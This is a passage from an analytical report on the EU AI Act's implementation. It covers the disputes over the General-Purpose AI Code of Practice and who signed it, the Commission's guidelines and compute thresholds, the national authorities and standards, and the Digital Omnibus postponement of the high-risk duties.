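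Benifei told Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that the lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the Code and urged every provider to sign it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). But in a letter with Voss and other MEPs, they objected to last-minute changes that had removed some public transparency and weakened the risk assessment provisions. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted. Voss said the MEPs still believed the Code narrowed the Act's scope.

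### Too strict or too weak

Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, said by contrast that the final Code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, although its safety measures had become leaner. Earlier, the Romanian think tank Europuls had attacked the second draft for reviving obligations that lawmakers had rejected, such as mandatory outside assessments of models. Its paper *A Rushed Code of Practice Risks Undermining Europe's AI Ambitions* warned that the Code could become an "undemocratic instrument". Like Benifei and Voss, Europuls accused the drafters of reopening a settled political deal, but it objected to stricter obligations rather than weaker ones.

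The complaint has some basis on outside assessments. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, and only a recital mentions independent external testing, where appropriate. The final Code does require external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one the provider has already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. Companies that still find this excessive can decline to sign, but they then have to show that their own methods are adequate, which takes considerable work.

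The accusation that American companies weakened the Code came from Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, so those companies could seek concessions by threatening not to sign.

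The drafts do show some weakening. The second draft required providers to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. From the third draft on, they had to do so only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) warned that less transparency would be a problem for smaller developers. The chairs said the change brought the Code closer to the Act. Industry groups had been asking for this, but that doesn't prove that lobbying was the reason. The companies didn't win on everything, since the treatment of fundamental rights became stricter in the final round. Benifei accepted that the companies had obtained "important concessions" and concluded that they had no excuse for not following the Code.

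### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Verfassungsblog had asked in July 2025 whether the Commission would allow such partial signatures. Article 56 expressly allows providers without systemic-risk models to limit themselves to the duties that apply to all providers, but xAI accepted only the chapter for the most advanced models.

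Meta, which makes the Llama models, refused to sign. It had announced its decision in February 2025, before the third draft was out, which Nemitz and Oueslati took as a sign that the decision had little to do with the Code's content. They argued that refusing could also be risky in American courts, where a judge might see it as a lack of reasonable care, but they cited no such case. Meta must still comply with the Act. When the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, it expected providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler. The Code therefore seems to serve as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

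## Guidelines, standards and deadlines: his 2024 expectations and the outcome

The Code of Practice is for makers of general-purpose models. Companies that sell or use AI systems, such as the hiring tools in the Act's high-risk tier, depend instead on guidelines from the Commission, technical standards and national authorities. In the DataCamp interview of November 2024, Nechita called the Act's phased timetable logical. The bans would apply six months after the law entered into force, the rules for models after one year, most other rules after two years, and the rules for AI in regulated products after three. He said the timetable would work only if the Commission provided concrete guidance within a year and member states set up their authorities.

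The order makes sense because a company can obey a ban by stopping the banned practice, but the provider of a high-risk system needs time to set up risk management, testing and documentation. Makers of medical devices and similar products also have to fit the new requirements into existing safety checks. The EU kept to the dates for the bans and for models, but in July 2026 it postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

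| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency and most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
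| High-risk systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The Commission's guidelines

By November 2025, a year after the interview, the Commission had published guidance on the main rules then in force, though it tended to do so at the last minute. The guidelines on prohibited practices came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, according to the law firm Arendt. The Commission also explained what counts as an AI system under the Act. Its guidelines on general-purpose models followed on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported that the transparency guidelines came out on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties were due to start on 2 August.

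The guidelines on high-risk systems came even later. They are meant to help companies work out whether their systems are high-risk, which is often unclear. For example, software that only converts job applications into a standard format might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission missed that deadline because it was still working through months of feedback, according to Andrews in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

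The Commission published a draft on 19 May, Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. Under the original timetable, companies would have reached the August deadline with only a draft, so the Commission did not meet Nechita's condition for high-risk systems.

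Nechita made a small mistake about how the list of high-risk uses can change. He said that the EU could update it through comitology, in which committees of national officials oversee the Commission's detailed rules. Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission instead changes the list through delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block. Parliament has no such veto in comitology. The Commission can add a use only within the areas the Act already lists. It must also consider how widely people use the system, how autonomous it is and whether they can reverse its outcomes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Implementation* (2024).

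### When a model counts as general-purpose

The guidelines on models are the best example of the concrete guidance Nechita wanted, and they changed the threshold he had used for when a model becomes general-purpose. He had put it at one billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. His figure has a basis in recital 98 of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to qualify.

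The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk remains 10^25 operations.

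Compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from. For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. Suppose that three developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute | Status under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
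| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 | Just below the general-purpose threshold |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, without presumed systemic risk |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |

With this much data, a model crosses the lower threshold at about 1.1 billion parameters and the upper one at about 111 billion, so Nechita's rule of thumb is very close. It is less accurate for other amounts of data. One model in the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the lower threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds that threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

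The smallest model in the table is also a borderline case. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so its true figure could be above or below the threshold. For the upper threshold, a provider must count more than the main training run. For example, it must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data for training the model, even for samples it later throws away. It can leave out the computation used for testing.

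The Commission first suggested a threshold of about 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). That would have covered the one-billion-parameter model. The Commission raised the number after concluding that its smaller reference models were unrepresentative, because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold, and possibly another 126, according to The Stack.

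The compute threshold has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually capable model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

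Nechita also discussed companies that modify someone else's model. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, which matters to the many European businesses that adapt existing models. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that means further training on more than 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses only about 0.007% of the original compute.

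If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission.

The Commission expects few companies to cross the one-third threshold at present. Its weakness is that a company could remove a model's safeguards with very little computation and stay below it. But the threshold is only an indicator, and the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

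### National authorities

Nechita's other condition was that member states set up their authorities. Each country needs at least two kinds (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Member states had to name both by 2 August 2025.

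Many countries missed the deadline. A week before it, some had still not formally chosen their authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Ireland named some 15 authorities that September and described itself as one of the few member states that were fully ready. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both kinds of authority, 12 had partly done so and six had named none, according to a count by the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Member states were still organising their enforcement in September, according to *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026).

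The European Commission can open infringement procedures against countries that fail to appoint a market surveillance authority, but these procedures are slow. Until a country appoints one, nobody there is responsible for enforcing most of the Act, including rules that the Omnibus did not postpone, such as the ban on social scoring. All member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, but many of these bodies already existed.

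A country without a notifying authority cannot approve the bodies that assess high-risk products, so manufacturers may have to look for an assessor elsewhere. The Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows bodies already approved under existing product safety laws to assess high-risk AI systems under certain conditions. This permission lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. It ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers that seek approval early.

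### Harmonised standards

Nechita did not discuss harmonised standards in the DataCamp interview, but their lateness became one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy and what records to keep. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, a company has to devise its own method and defend it to the authorities.

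The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, although the two bodies had aimed to finish by the end of the year.

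Model makers have no harmonised standards either, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers model makers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. The Code is legally weaker, because only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In the summer of 2025 the Commission was still promising to keep the Act's timetable. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. The final law delays them by the full 16 months for systems in the listed areas and by a year for AI in regulated products. It also moves machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

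The European Parliament and Council justified the new dates by citing delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities. They concluded that keeping the August 2026 deadline could raise costs significantly. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told MEPs in January 2026 that the extra time would give companies legal certainty. More than 110 European businesses had asked for a two-year pause. Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, argued that policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

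That argument is strong, because a small company selling a hiring tool could not have used standards that did not exist, and penalising it for guessing wrong about an unfinished guideline would have been unfair. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also thought the missing guidance and standards made the original deadline unrealistic for many businesses.

Laura Caroli, who had negotiated the Act as an adviser to Benifei, opposed the delay. She told Andrews that it would create more uncertainty, because nobody knew whether the Omnibus would pass or in what form. She also thought it undermined confidence in the Act and made it seem that the Commission had concentrated on changing the law rather than carrying it out. Some EU lawmakers suspected that large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which followed months of pressure from the US government.

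Caroli was right about the uncertainty. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, so a cautious company had to prepare for a deadline that was then postponed. The Omnibus ended that problem, but it does not guarantee that the remaining standards will be ready by December 2027, and another delay would be harder to defend.

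The delay also has a more lasting drawback. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, as long as their design does not change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements. With sixteen more months, more systems will qualify for the exemption, and the people they assess may go without the Act's protections for years.

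### What became of the AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, the Act has required all providers and deployers to make sure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI have a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Nechita called this duty soft, and the description fits, since the law did not define that level and set no specific fine.

Lawmakers nevertheless decided that the AI literacy duty was too demanding. The preamble to the Omnibus refers to "stringent obligations" and a burden, particularly on smaller companies. The Commission had wanted only to encourage companies to train their staff, but the final text keeps a weaker legal duty. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of such measures. An employer that uses a hiring tool should still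 train its recruiters, but it has less reason to fear a dispute about whether they learned enough.

### Whether companies should comply early

Nechita advised companies to move towards compliance even if it was unclear whether the rules applied to them. Lewis Silkin gave similar advice in May 2026, after the political agreement on the delay. The firm thought 18 months would pass quickly for a company that has to review its existing AI systems, set up risk management, write technical documentation and perhaps undergo an outside assessment. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause.

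The Act supports the advice for one common grey area. A provider that believes its system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a listed area such as hiring, must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration but kept both duties. Once the rules apply, authorities can ask for the assessment, and a company that hasn't examined its product will have little to show them.

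Still, following the advice too thoroughly could have been expensive. A company that built a complete compliance system for August 2026 had to do so without standards or final guidelines, and may now have to redo part of the work. The exemption for older systems even benefits a company that puts its product on the market before the deadline and then leaves it unchanged. That advantage may not last long for software, because a significant design change triggers the full requirements.

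The advice is therefore most sound for work that is useful under any version of the rules, such as listing the AI systems a company uses, recording how it tests them and deciding who oversees them. A company has less reason to pay for a full conformity assessment before the relevant standards exist, unless its customers already demand one.
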